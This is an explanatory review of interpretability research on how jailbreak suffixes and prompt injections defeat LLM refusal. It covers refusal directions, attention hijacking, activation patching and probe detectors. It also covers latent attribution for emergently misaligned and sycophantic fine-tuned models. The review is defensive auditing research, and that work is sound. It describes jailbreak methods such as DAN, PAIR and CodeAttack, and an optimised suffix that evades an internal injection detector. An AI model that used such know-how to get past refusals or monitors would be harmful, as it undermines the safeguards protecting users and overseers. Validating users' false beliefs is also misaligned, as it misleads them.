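If u = (4, 3) and s = (3, 1), then D = (12 + 3) / (16 + 9) = 0.6. A suffix gets a low or negative score if its vectors point against the rest of the sum, even if those vectors are long. Attention weights alone don't show this, because a head can attend heavily to a token and still pass on very little from it.

Optimised suffixes had unusually high dominance scores, and the more universal suffixes tended to score higher. At layer 20 of Gemma's 26, dominance and universality had a correlation of 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. On Qwen2.5 the correlation was 0.62. The Gemma interval is about as wide as 350 unrelated suffixes would give, which is closer to the 300 optimisation runs than to the full count of 1,200 suffixes. In Gemma, dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality (0.55 squared).

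Some of the remainder may involve the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) defines three quantities that might predict whether a suffix carries over to new cases: how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the state back against that direction, and how far it pushes the state sideways, at right angles to it. All three correlated strongly with transfer, while similarity in meaning between requests correlated only weakly. The correlation with the sideways push suggests that a suffix has to change more than refusal, because that movement leaves the refusal signal untouched.

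### What the internal analysis added

An auditor can tell that the suffix caused the failure without looking inside the model or using the dominance score, because removing the suffix brings the refusal back. They can also find out which suffixes are universal by running them on all 741 requests, which is more accurate than inferring it from a correlation of 0.55.

Having traced the attack to the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the top 1% of contributions to those tokens, ranked by dominance. Attack success fell from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, with a small loss in general usefulness. These drops are also evidence that the contributions help cause the attack's success, which the correlation between dominance and success could not show on its own.

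Ben-Tov and colleagues assembled the test set so that about 60% of the prompts would succeed. The relative drop is therefore informative, but the 60% doesn't estimate how often such attacks work in practice. They also fixed the prompts beforehand, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who knows of the defence and optimises new suffixes against the model with the suppression switched on. If flooding the template tokens no longer worked, such an attacker might find suffixes that use the direct route or spread their influence over many small contributions outside the top 1%.

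The usefulness measure may also be unreliable, since Canesse and colleagues found over-refusal despite nearly unchanged knowledge scores. The suppression weakens the strongest influences on the template tokens, and in an ordinary prompt those may be the words that make a question harmless. Trying harmless requests similar to the test requests would show whether this happens.

The largest gap is that Ben-Tov and colleagues did not compare their intervention with any defence that works without internals, such as a filter that rejects prompts containing gibberish, so the experiment can't show how much locating the mechanism helps a developer. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds terms to the training objective to hinder suffix optimisation, without first localising anything, and reports an attack success rate of 0.0% in some of its tests. Those tests differ from Ben-Tov and colleagues',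 so the two defences can't be ranked, but they do show that a strong defence is possible without localisation.

Understanding the mechanism can also help explain why existing defences work, which gives developers a better chance of predicting which attacks will get around them. *Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes a related account, in which several kinds of jailbreak draw the model's attention away from the unsafe part of the prompt. It finds that two existing defences work to the extent that they restore that attention, though neither was designed to do so. It then proposes a third, which sharpens the attention scores over the user's prompt so that they concentrate on the unsafe request.

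Ben-Tov and colleagues report that attackers can also use the finding to make suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, with no extra computation.

### Beyond one attack on small models

The evidence for localization comes from one search method, GCG, and the evidence for suppression from three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Later work has extended parts of the account and narrowed others.

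The closest follow-up, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, connects a suffix's hold on attention to the refusal signal it has to suppress, a link that was missing in 2025. The conference paper covers several models and several ways of optimising suffixes. Certain tokens, such as punctuation and chat-format markers, attract far more attention than their content warrants, and researchers call them attention sinks. Tokens in jailbreak suffixes tend to become sinks, and weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The paper traces the sinks' effect to small shifts along the refusal direction, which add up from layer to layer until the refusal signal is gone.

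The position of the optimised text matters, however. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) placed it before the request instead of after it and found that, at most layers, attention stayed mainly on the request even when the jailbreak succeeded.

That restricts the hijacking account to text between the request and the reply. Unlike a suffix, a prefix comes before the request, so the request's tokens can take in information from it and pass its harmful influence on to the template tokens. A score that counts only what flows directly from the optimised text would then be low.

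Jailbreaks written in ordinary language differ even more widely. *HARC* (2026) measures two signals while the model reads a prompt, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and compares three attacks. DAN, a role-play prompt that tells the model it has no restrictions, suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. With PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, the refusal signal is active but the harmfulness signal turns negative. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppresses both, so the signals look much like those for a harmless prompt. The signals often return while the model writes its reply. With DAN and PAIR, the refusal signal is strong during the reply but comes too late to stop the model from complying.

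The separation of the two signals also makes sense of a disagreement in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues noted that previous research had found that suffixes hardly alter the model's representation of harmfulness, whereas they saw the refusal direction collapse. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a refusal direction at the template tokens, and found that one can change without the other. A suffix comes after the instruction and can't change the model's states there, so any information about harm in those states survives the attack. The attack changes how much of that information reaches the template tokens.

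*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) separates the attention heads of a larger model, Llama-3 70B, into two groups by their response to jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts wrapped around a request. The words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally. The words of the template strongly suppressed the first group, with a median contribution of about −4, while the second group kept a positive contribution of about +2. The 8-billion-parameter models in the study showed the same pattern. A safety signal that persists under attack could be useful to a monitor even when it no longer controls the reply, but this result for templates may not carry over to optimised suffixes.

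Work since 2024 suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Researchers still extract a refusal direction by the same subtraction, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does for newer 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families. But Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), cited in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is too vague. The directions were distinct, though the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing the model along any of them still produced the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing what it shouldn't, and removing a direction left other components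 of refusal in place. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because all refusals share a core of latents, while other latents shape the style of each kind.

An auditor can therefore use a single direction to measure refusal, but it may not explain why a jailbreak works. A drop in the refusal signal when a suffix is added means something has interfered with refusal, but the model may still comply when the signal stays high, as PAIR shows.

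Localization to a few tokens may also be unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced 30 pairs of adversarial prompts through Llama-2 7B, using sparse autoencoders to build a graph of how latents influence one another. Successful jailbreaks sent the computation along different paths, and the amount of rerouting correlated with success, while fixed properties of the graph did not predict it. Targeted interventions based on the graphs proved difficult because the relevant computation was spread over many latents. Thirty pairs on one 2023 model is limited evidence. In the suffix study, by contrast, every GCG suffix sits directly before the template tokens, which is part of what made the mechanism easy to find and suppress.

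## Prompt injections that succeed compared with ones that fail

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The attacker can type it into the chat or leave it in an email or web page that the model will read later. It usually consists of ordinary sentences and can sit anywhere in the prompt, so an auditor has no obvious place to look for its effect. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a place by comparing injections that worked with ones that failed.

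Their main attacks come from fixed sets of prompts. They gave five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer-service assistant for an invented company. They then tested the models with blunt demands to drop the role, attacks disguised as stories or role-play, and harmless questions. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, which complied with 28% of the 300 attacks in the main set. They used a search only in two side experiments. In one, they tried to evade an attack detector. In the other, they tuned a GCG suffix on 20 attacks and added it to the other 280, after which compliance fell to 10%.

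A fixed set of attacks avoids some of the selection bias of a search. The failed attacks also serve as inputs that don't elicit the behaviour, with no extra work. But the successful and failed attacks are different prompts, so comparing them mixes any differences in wording or subject with the difference between complying and resisting.

### The layer sweep

At each layer, Wen and colleagues averaged the states at the last prompt token over the runs that resisted the injection. In each run that complied, they replaced the state at the same layer and position with this average, then let the model write its reply. The model complied in 84 of 300 runs (28%), so each run that switches to resisting adds about 1.2 percentage points to the flip rate.

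The flip rate was 3.6% at layer 1 and 15.5% at layer 16. It reached 90.5% at layer 24 (91.7% in a second tabulation, a difference of one run) and stayed between 86% and 89% at layers 28, 32 and 36. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The other models followed the same pattern, with no meaningful effect in the first 37% of their layers and peaks between 63% and 91% of the way through.

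Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes the attack early and acts on it late. But the sweep patches only the last token. A patch there at layer 1 leaves every token of the attack in place, and the 35 layers above can still use them. The patch would therefore fail even if the early layers had already done the important processing at the attack's own tokens. Kumar and Ahuja, who could patch any token of a jailbreak, restored refusal on a 32-layer Llama model in every test case by layer 7. They studied jailbreaks, not prompt injections, and scored refusal by the first token of the reply, but their result suggests that the weak early effect is specific to the last token and doesn't hold for early layers in general.

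### What the other donors rule out

A patch can change a reply simply by disturbing the model, so Wen and colleagues repeated the intervention with three other donors. A random change of the same size tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. The average of compliant runs tested whether the effect came from replacing an individual state with an average. The average over harmless questions tested whether the patch only erased the attack. All three had much smaller effects than the resistant average at layer 24.

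The results are clearest for the disguised attacks. The resistant average, taken only from blunt attacks, flipped 96.5% of the disguised ones at layer 30. The compliant average and the random change flipped none, but the average over harmless questions flipped 42.1%. Erasing the attack may therefore explain much of the effect, leaving about 54 percentage points for something specific to resisting.

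None of these controls deals with the difference in content between the two groups. For that, Wen and colleagues used prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to resistance when the model sampled several replies. They patched layer 24 at the last prompt token and measured how often the model resisted:

| State placed at layer 24 | Share of replies that resist |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.57 |
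| Average of resistant runs | 0.93 |
| Resistant donor with matched content | 0.87 |
| Average of compliant runs | 0.54 |
| Random change of equal size | 0.15 |

Every row uses the same prompts, so the differences between rows can't come from which prompts the model happened to comply with. A model computes the state at the last prompt token before it samples any of the reply, so that state is identical whether the reply goes on to comply or resist. A prompt therefore can't be its own donor at this position, and the resistant state has to come from other prompts with other content. The matched donor, which is closer in content, produced 0.30 of the 0.36 gain, which suggests that content explains only a small part of the effect. Wen and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, so it is hard to tell whether 0.87 and 0.93 really differ.

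The random change lowered resistance by more than the resistant average raised it. The state at layer 24 is evidently easy to disturb, but disturbance lowers resistance here, so it can't explain the rise.

The row for compliant runs is harder to reconcile with the idea that this state carries the choice between complying and resisting. If it did, inserting the average state from runs that complied should have lowered resistance well below 0.57, but resistance hardly changed. One possible reason is that resistant replies are similar, since the model declines and returns to the company's products, while each compliant reply does whatever that attack asked. An average of resistant states would then still act as an instruction to decline, while an average of compliant states would blend many different tasks. On that reading, the experiment found a state that produces refusals, but not one that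 controls the choice in both directions.

Wen and colleagues also used the compliant average to choose layer 24. The raw flip rates plateau from that layer to the last, but at layers 28 to 32 the compliant average began to cause resistance too, so the high flip rates there are partly a general effect of overwriting the state.

### Eight dimensions out of 2,560

The state at each position of Qwen3-4B consists of 2,560 numbers. To see how many of them the patch needs, Wen and colleagues replaced the state h of a compliant run with

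h′ = h + Pₖ(μ − h)

where μ is the resistant average and Pₖ keeps only the part of the change that lies along k directions. These are the k directions in which the compliant and resistant states vary most. With k = 1 the flip rate was 33.3%, with k = 8 it was 81.0%, and with k = 16 it was 89.3%, against 90.5% for the full state. In a separate version of the experiment, eight such directions flipped 85.7% of runs and eight random directions with matched energy flipped 38.1%. Qwen3-32B needed 64 directions to pass 80%, but its full patch reached only 81.3%, and eight directions already gave 72.5%.

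A patch of this kind keeps most of the compliant run's state and takes a few coordinates from elsewhere, so the result may be a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper also reports that patches along a difference of averages produce states outside the natural range in practice. Such a patch can be harmless, or it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected behaviour. A random control doesn't rule out the second case, because a random change may not activate the same pathway.

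### A leverage point

Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 24 flipped 90.5% of runs. Replacing only the output of that layer's attention heads flipped 21.4%, as did replacing only the output of its MLP. Most of what the full patch changes therefore came from earlier layers.

Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a leverage point, not the place where the model computes whether to comply. By this depth, information from the prompt has collected at the last token, but the model has not yet committed to a first word. They checked the timing by converting each layer's state into word probabilities and comparing those of "Sure" and "Sorry". Layer 23 strengthened the model's leaning towards resistance, and layer 25 settled its commitment to comply.

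An auditor can use a leverage point to intervene, but it doesn't explain why one injection works and a similar one fails. Explaining that would require tracing the signal back to the earlier attention heads that produced it and the words those heads attended to. The attention knockouts that Ben-Tov and colleagues applied to jailbreak suffixes come closer to such an explanation, because they cut particular routes between tokens.

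More generally, a successful intervention on a component may not show that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, chose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because probes could read truthfulness from them. The best edit they could train at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning without that restriction. But edits trained at 16 random heads often did as well, as did edits at five of 24 randomly chosen single heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also notes that a successful edit does not show that the edited component is necessary or the best one to edit.

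The objection applies less directly to Wen and colleagues' work, because they used averages of states that the model had produced itself, and a trained edit has much more freedom to force an outcome. Their sweep also shows that the same kind of donor fails at most earlier layers, though it can't rule out that a different donor would succeed there.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Wen and colleagues then drew 300 injections with much more varied phrasing from two public collections. They computed the resistant average from half of them and patched it into the 90 compliant runs in the other half. At most 11 of those runs (12.2%) flipped, compared with one for a random change. Donors from the customer-service attacks flipped somewhat more, 18.9%, so a poor match between donor and target does not explain the low rate. They conclude that the difference between the averages is weaker and less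 consistent when phrasing varies.

They also conclude that the location is stable even where the effect is small, because the peak is again at layer 24. But that peak is only two runs higher than the plateau from layer 26 to layer 36, so the data support a rise after the middle of the network but give little evidence about the exact layer. Two other public sets, with more formulaic attacks, gave higher rates at layer 24. The patch flipped 70% of 23 runs in one set, against 13% for the random control, and 66% of 44 runs in the other, against 32%. By the last layer, the patch and the control had equal rates in both sets.

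The clearest failure to localize the behaviour came with instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues built 600 such prompts on 300 topics, and Qwen3-4B complied with 150 of them. Patching in the average activations from runs that resisted flipped at most 43.3% of cases, at layer 36. A random change of equal size flipped the same share, and so did the average activations from runs that complied. Without those two controls, the result would have looked like a moderately successful localization.

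They suspected that the donor was the problem, because an average over 300 topics is close to the average of the whole collection and so differs from any one compliant state mostly in topic and hardly at all in resistance. To test this, they took the cleaner contrast from blunt attacks and applied it to an earlier pilot set of 60 hidden-instruction prompts, of which 44 had succeeded. At layer 24, it flipped 95.5% of the 44 successes, while the pilot's own resistant average flipped 15.9%.

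This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Wen and colleagues point out that the pilot is a different collection from the one where the patch failed. The pilot's average also comes from only 16 resistant runs, and it may have done badly because that is too few. The direct test would be to apply the clean donor to the 150 compliant runs of the larger set.

It is also unclear what the 95.5% means. Wen and colleagues describe the patched replies as coherent refusals, but the right response to a document with a hidden instruction is usually to ignore it and answer the user. If the donor carries a general tendency to decline, patching it in would stop these attacks even if they used a different mechanism from blunt ones. Patching the donor into harmless customer questions would help test this, since a general tendency would make the model decline those too.

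A single patch had little effect in three further settings. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the peak flip rate fell to 21%. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, reached 6%, against 4% for a random change. In simulated agents running on Mistral-7B, a small open model, patches at the last prompt token, or at the token where the model names the attacker's action, did no better than random changes at any layer. A probe could still detect the injected text perfectly from the first layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models and agents reach the outcome over many generated tokens, the same obstacle Aghzal and colleagues met with web agents.

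### Choosing a layer for a detector

Wen and colleagues also claim that the layer where patching works best is the best place for a detector, and that this confirms their account. They trained linear classifiers to separate attacks from 100 harmless questions written with suspicious-sounding vocabulary. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing), was 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. When they spelled attacks with digits in place of letters, the layer 1 detector caught 13.3% of the attacks and the other two caught all of them.

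This comparison covers only three layers, too few to show that detectors work best where patching has the most effect. Layer 36 also fits that claim badly. Patching there flipped 88% of runs, nearly as many as at layer 24, but the detector there was about as poor as the one at layer 1. The patching effect at layer 36 may be mostly nonspecific, which could explain the mismatch. Even so, the middle layer may have a better detector than the first and last for unrelated reasons. The detector also measures something different from the patch, because its training labels record whether an attack is present, regardless of what the model then does.

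In other work, the layer where a probe reads a concept best often differs from the layer where steering changes the output most. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. In one model, a probe read emotion best at layer 27, but adding an emotion direction changed the output most around layer 20. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate measures to choose the two layers from the start.

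In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents running on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The best layer was the second of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) casts doubt on this apparent counterexample by showing that the usual evaluation of such probes can reward shortcuts. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", the same moments in the same task without the injection. Adding clean twins and harmless lookalikes to the training data cut this to 17%.

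When a detector performs best at an early layer, shortcuts may therefore be part of the reason. The results from Wen and colleagues are consistent with this: their layer 1 classifier scored 1.00 against ordinary questions but 0.888 against harder ones. Which layer looks best depends on the harmless examples the detector has to reject, much as the result of patching depends on the partner input.

An auditor who only wants a detector can skip the patching, train a classifier at every layer and keep the one that does best on such examples. Reading the internal state does seem worthwhile. An off-the-shelf text classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.709 on the harder set, though Kale and Vishwanath found that their matched training data improved a text-only filter too. The internal detector's advantage shrinks against an attacker who has the model's weights. Wen and colleagues optimised a suffix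 against the layer 24 detector while keeping the model compliant. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector's catch rate fell from 100% to 47.5%, while the text classifier's fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

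## Good and bad replies to the same prompt

A language model picks each word of its reply partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmful and harmless replies. Two such runs have the same input, which makes them a closer contrast pair than any two different prompts. But the identical input also leaves nothing to patch, so Wen and colleagues had to take their resistant donors from other prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) developed another way to use such pairs at OpenAI, described in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

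### What the two runs share

The model computes its states on the prompt before the reply begins, so they are the same in both runs at every layer. The states on the reply's tokens differ only because the words already written differ.

The random draw therefore decided which attempt went wrong, and analysing the model's internals cannot explain the draw. That analysis can help explain why the bad reply was fairly likely, because something in how the model processed the prompt may have raised the probability of that reply relative to the good one.

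The method needs prompts that sometimes lead to a good reply and sometimes to a bad one. If a prompt elicits the bad behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 10,000 samples to get a single bad reply. If it elicits the behaviour every time, there is no good reply to compare. Searches that reward reliable elicitation, like those described earlier, will tend to return prompts that elicit the behaviour too consistently for this method.

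### Deriving the attribution

The loss L of a reply is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply to the prompt, so a lower loss means a more likely reply. Let a be the model's state at one prompt token in a middle layer, and let d be the unit vector in the direction of one sparse autoencoder latent. The dot product a · d measures how far the state extends along d. Let ā be the average state over a wide range of prompts.

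To find out whether the latent contributed to the reply, one can set a · d to its average value, leave the rest of the state alone, and measure the change in loss:

ΔL = L(a · d set to ā · d) − L(unchanged)

If ΔL is positive, replacing the latent's activation with its average (mean ablation) makes the reply less likely, so the latent's unusual activity was helping to produce it. Measuring ΔL directly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and the autoencoders that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use typically have two million latents.

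They estimate it from the gradient instead. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the state increases, so g · d is how fast it rises as the state moves along d. Setting the latent to its average moves the state along d by (ā − a) · d. Multiplying the rate by the distance gives

ΔL ≈ (g · d) × ((ā − a) · d) = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

The right-hand side is the latent's attribution. One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, supplies g at every prompt token, and calculating the products for all two million latents then takes little compute. With 35 pairs of replies, an auditor needs 70 backward passes. The formula has the same form as Kumar and Ahuja's for jailbreaks, a rate times a distance. They measured the distance to the state of a donor prompt. Here the two runs have identical states, so the distance is measured to the average instead.

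Suppose a latent's activation is 2 above its average. For the misaligned reply, g · d is −0.4, so the attribution is −(−0.4)(2) = 0.8. For the aligned reply, g · d is +0.1, so the attribution is −(0.1)(2) = −0.2. The difference is 1.0. If L covers the whole reply, raising the latent from its average to this activation made the misaligned reply about 2.2 times as likely and the aligned reply about 0.8 times as likely, so the odds of the misaligned reply over the aligned one rose by a factor of about 2.7.

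Because a − ā is the same for both replies, the difference can be written as

−((g_bad − g_good) · d)((a − ā) · d)

Only the gradients differ between the two replies. A latent that is 10 above its average, with a gradient of −0.4 for both replies, has an attribution of 4 for each, so the difference is zero. A latent that tracks the language of the conversation might do this, since it makes every reply in that language more likely. A latent at its average also scores zero, however steep its gradients, because they are multiplied by zero, whereas ranking latents by gradient alone would include it. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient finds latents that could best push the model towards a reply, while attribution estimates which ones did.

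A latent can also score highly when its activation is unusually low. If its activation is 2 below average and its gradient for the misaligned reply is +0.4, the attribution is −(0.4)(−2) = 0.8, the same as before. This latent makes the misaligned reply less likely, so its low activation contributed to that reply.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the tokens of the prompt, then over many prompts and pairs. They can do this because a latent is the same direction on every prompt. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one pair, such as a reply that happens to mention a bank, but it can't remove differences that most pairs share. If the misaligned replies are usually longer or angrier than the aligned ones, latents for length or anger will also score highly.

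They also recommend computing attribution on replies sampled from the model. A reply written by someone else may be one the model would almost never give, in which case explaining its probability would reveal little about the model's actual failures.

### How good the estimate is

The estimate treats the loss as a straight line between the latent's actual value and its average, so it can be far off where the true curve bends. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a gradient measured on the flat part of an S-shaped curve, where the slope is nearly zero even though a larger change would matter a lot.

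Guo and colleagues also tested gradient estimates on interventions of different sizes. For small steps, the estimate matched the real effect almost exactly. For steps as large as a latent's highest observed activation, it still got the direction right for nearly all latents. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most of them. Returning a latent to its average is usually a change within the ordinary range, where the formula is most reliable. The estimate is less useful for predicting strong steering.

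The choice of approximation also affects which parts rank highest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two refinements of the basic formula on six tasks and five models, using each to select the attention heads and MLPs that contributed most to an answer. For the same task, the two methods' selections had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. Selections by one of the methods for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The result concerns whole components and may not hold for latents, but it is a reason to test top-ranked parts by intervention before trusting the ranking.

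### Two case studies

OpenAI's earlier work on this problem compared two versions of a model, one of them fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small dataset. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, can begin to recommend crime in answers to unrelated questions, a side effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after such fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered with each of the top 1,000, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's state at every token as it wrote. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named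 the toxic persona latent, ranked tenth by rise in activity.

Ranking latents by how much they change during fine-tuning requires a second, closely related model that lacks the behaviour, and the latents that change most may not cause it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead ranked latents by the difference in their attribution between good and bad replies to the same prompt, which requires only the misbehaving model. They still used steering to check whether the latents cause the behaviour.

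In their first case study, the model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt, and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. To see what a latent might represent, they listed the words in the vocabulary whose output vectors lie closest to its direction. The words for the top-ranked latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, they used 148 pairs and again took the top 100 latents.

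They steered with each latent by subtracting it from the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour declined, and by adding it to a separate well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the replies. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. In both case studies and both directions, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

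Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this unsurprising, since attribution, unlike a difference in activity, estimates a causal effect. The comparison shows that an auditor can rank latents without a second model and get better results than with one. The auditor still needs a well-behaved model to test whether adding a latent starts the behaviour, but subtracting the latent requires only the misbehaving model.

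Changes in activity were also a weak guide to which latents cause misalignment in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They took the 200 latents whose activity had risen most in each fine-tuning domain, read descriptions of them, and selected about 30 candidates per model. One in five candidates induced misalignment when used for steering, and a latent's rank by change in activity had no correlation with its steering effect. Selecting latents by their descriptions did help. On three of the models, steering with the selected latents gave an average misalignment rate of 2.2 to 4.6%, compared with 0.06 to 0.20% for random latents from the same pool.

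### The provocative latent

The same latent ranked first by attribution difference in both case studies. It also had the strongest steering effect of the latents tested in each, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must be in percentage points, because the well-behaved model in that experiment showed no misalignment before steering. Attribution ranked this latent first before anyone steered with it, so its large effect can't be just the luckiest of a hundred or more measurements.

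Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" latent. The words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the web texts that most activate the latent as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. It described the replies produced by steering with the latent as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric.

They leave open why one latent controls two such different behaviours. Both may come from a single disposition towards extreme replies, which fine-tuning or other training can strengthen. Or the latent may mainly control tone. A model that writes in an incendiary style will tend to declare users right and their opponents wicked, and a grader would reasonably mark many such replies as undesirable validation, even if the original model's failures were mild and polite. The attribution result is some evidence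 against this, since it comes from replies the model wrote without steering. But a latent for emphasis would still rank first in both sets of pairs if the unwanted replies in each were more emphatic than the good ones.

An auditor could separate these explanations by choosing pairs with a similar tone, such as two calm replies, one validating a false belief and the other correcting it. If the provocative latent still ranked first, tone would be a poor explanation. A person reading the 148 pairs might also notice that the unwanted replies were more dramatic, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't test how much of their finding a reader could discover this way. But reading the pairs couldn't provide the evidence that a single direction inside the model can produce both behaviours.

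### What steering can establish

If adding a latent starts a behaviour, the latent can cause that behaviour. This doesn't show that the latent caused it in the unsteered model. Joshi and colleagues point out that other components may be equally able to produce it.

Vetter and colleagues steered a well-behaved version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a latent for harmful jailbreak personas, and it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35%. Because steering with the latent can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning did, the steering effect can't measure how much the latent contributed to the misalignment from fine-tuning.

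The size of the push is part of the reason. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a steering vector recreates a state that the model reaches by itself. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A steering vector built from correctly ordered examples restored the right behaviour. They also copied in the state that the model naturally has after correct examples. Doing this only at the layer where the vector was added had less than 2% of the effect of doing it at that layer and every later one. The successful vectors were 77 times the size of the natural change in one model and 26 times in the other. When scaled down to the natural size, they had little effect.

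Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the experiment can't show how common such oversized effects are, but it does show that a vector can reliably produce a behaviour without recreating the state that normally leads to it. In another experiment, they edited the state that the model computes from. They trained models to track a state through a sequence of moves, then changed the internal record of the current state without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. This is stronger evidence than ordinary steering provides, because the edit's effect depended on the next move, which a general push towards one answer would not have produced.

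Steering a latent in one direction can also affect misalignment much more than steering it in the other. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the latents that induced misalignment most strongly in two of the models did not consistently suppress it when subtracted from misaligned versions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found the reverse among latents that had become less active during bad-advice fine-tuning. Restoring some of them made misaligned models behave well, but suppressing them in the original model produced little misalignment. The most effective of these latents brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% incoherence. It is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the researchers interpret it as part of the model's helpful-assistant persona. Such a latent could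 protect against misalignment even if losing it isn't enough to cause any.

Attribution partly makes up for what steering lacks, because it uses the latent's actual activity on the prompt. But it is only an estimate from a gradient, and the auditor computes it without changing any reply. To check the formula more closely, the auditor could run new prompts with each of the top 100 latents set to its average and count how often the model still misbehaves. Subtracting a latent's direction, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did, can push the state well beyond that average.

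Even a latent that passes this check may not be the only one that can produce the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 latents in Llama-3.1 8B that could both induce and reduce misalignment. They then repeated the harmful fine-tuning, penalising any movement of those latents in the misaligned direction. A strong penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were then incoherent. When fine-tuning continued for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned. Patching located its source at or before the constrained layer, and a new search there found other latents that could steer it. The original 20 latents accounted for much of the effect during the first pass, but with more training the model could become misaligned without them.

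### Do the components carry over?

Latents or attention heads may look more important than they are if their effect is measured on the same prompts used to select them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore selected latents on the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues and measured the effect on a separate set. All the reductions reported above come from the separate set. The penalty worked somewhat better on the selection prompts. Penalising the 20 latents, which were found with a model trained on bad financial advice, also reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and increased incoherence by about 3 percentage points. These were all fine-tunes of the same Llama model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole search with a different autoencoder for a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model.

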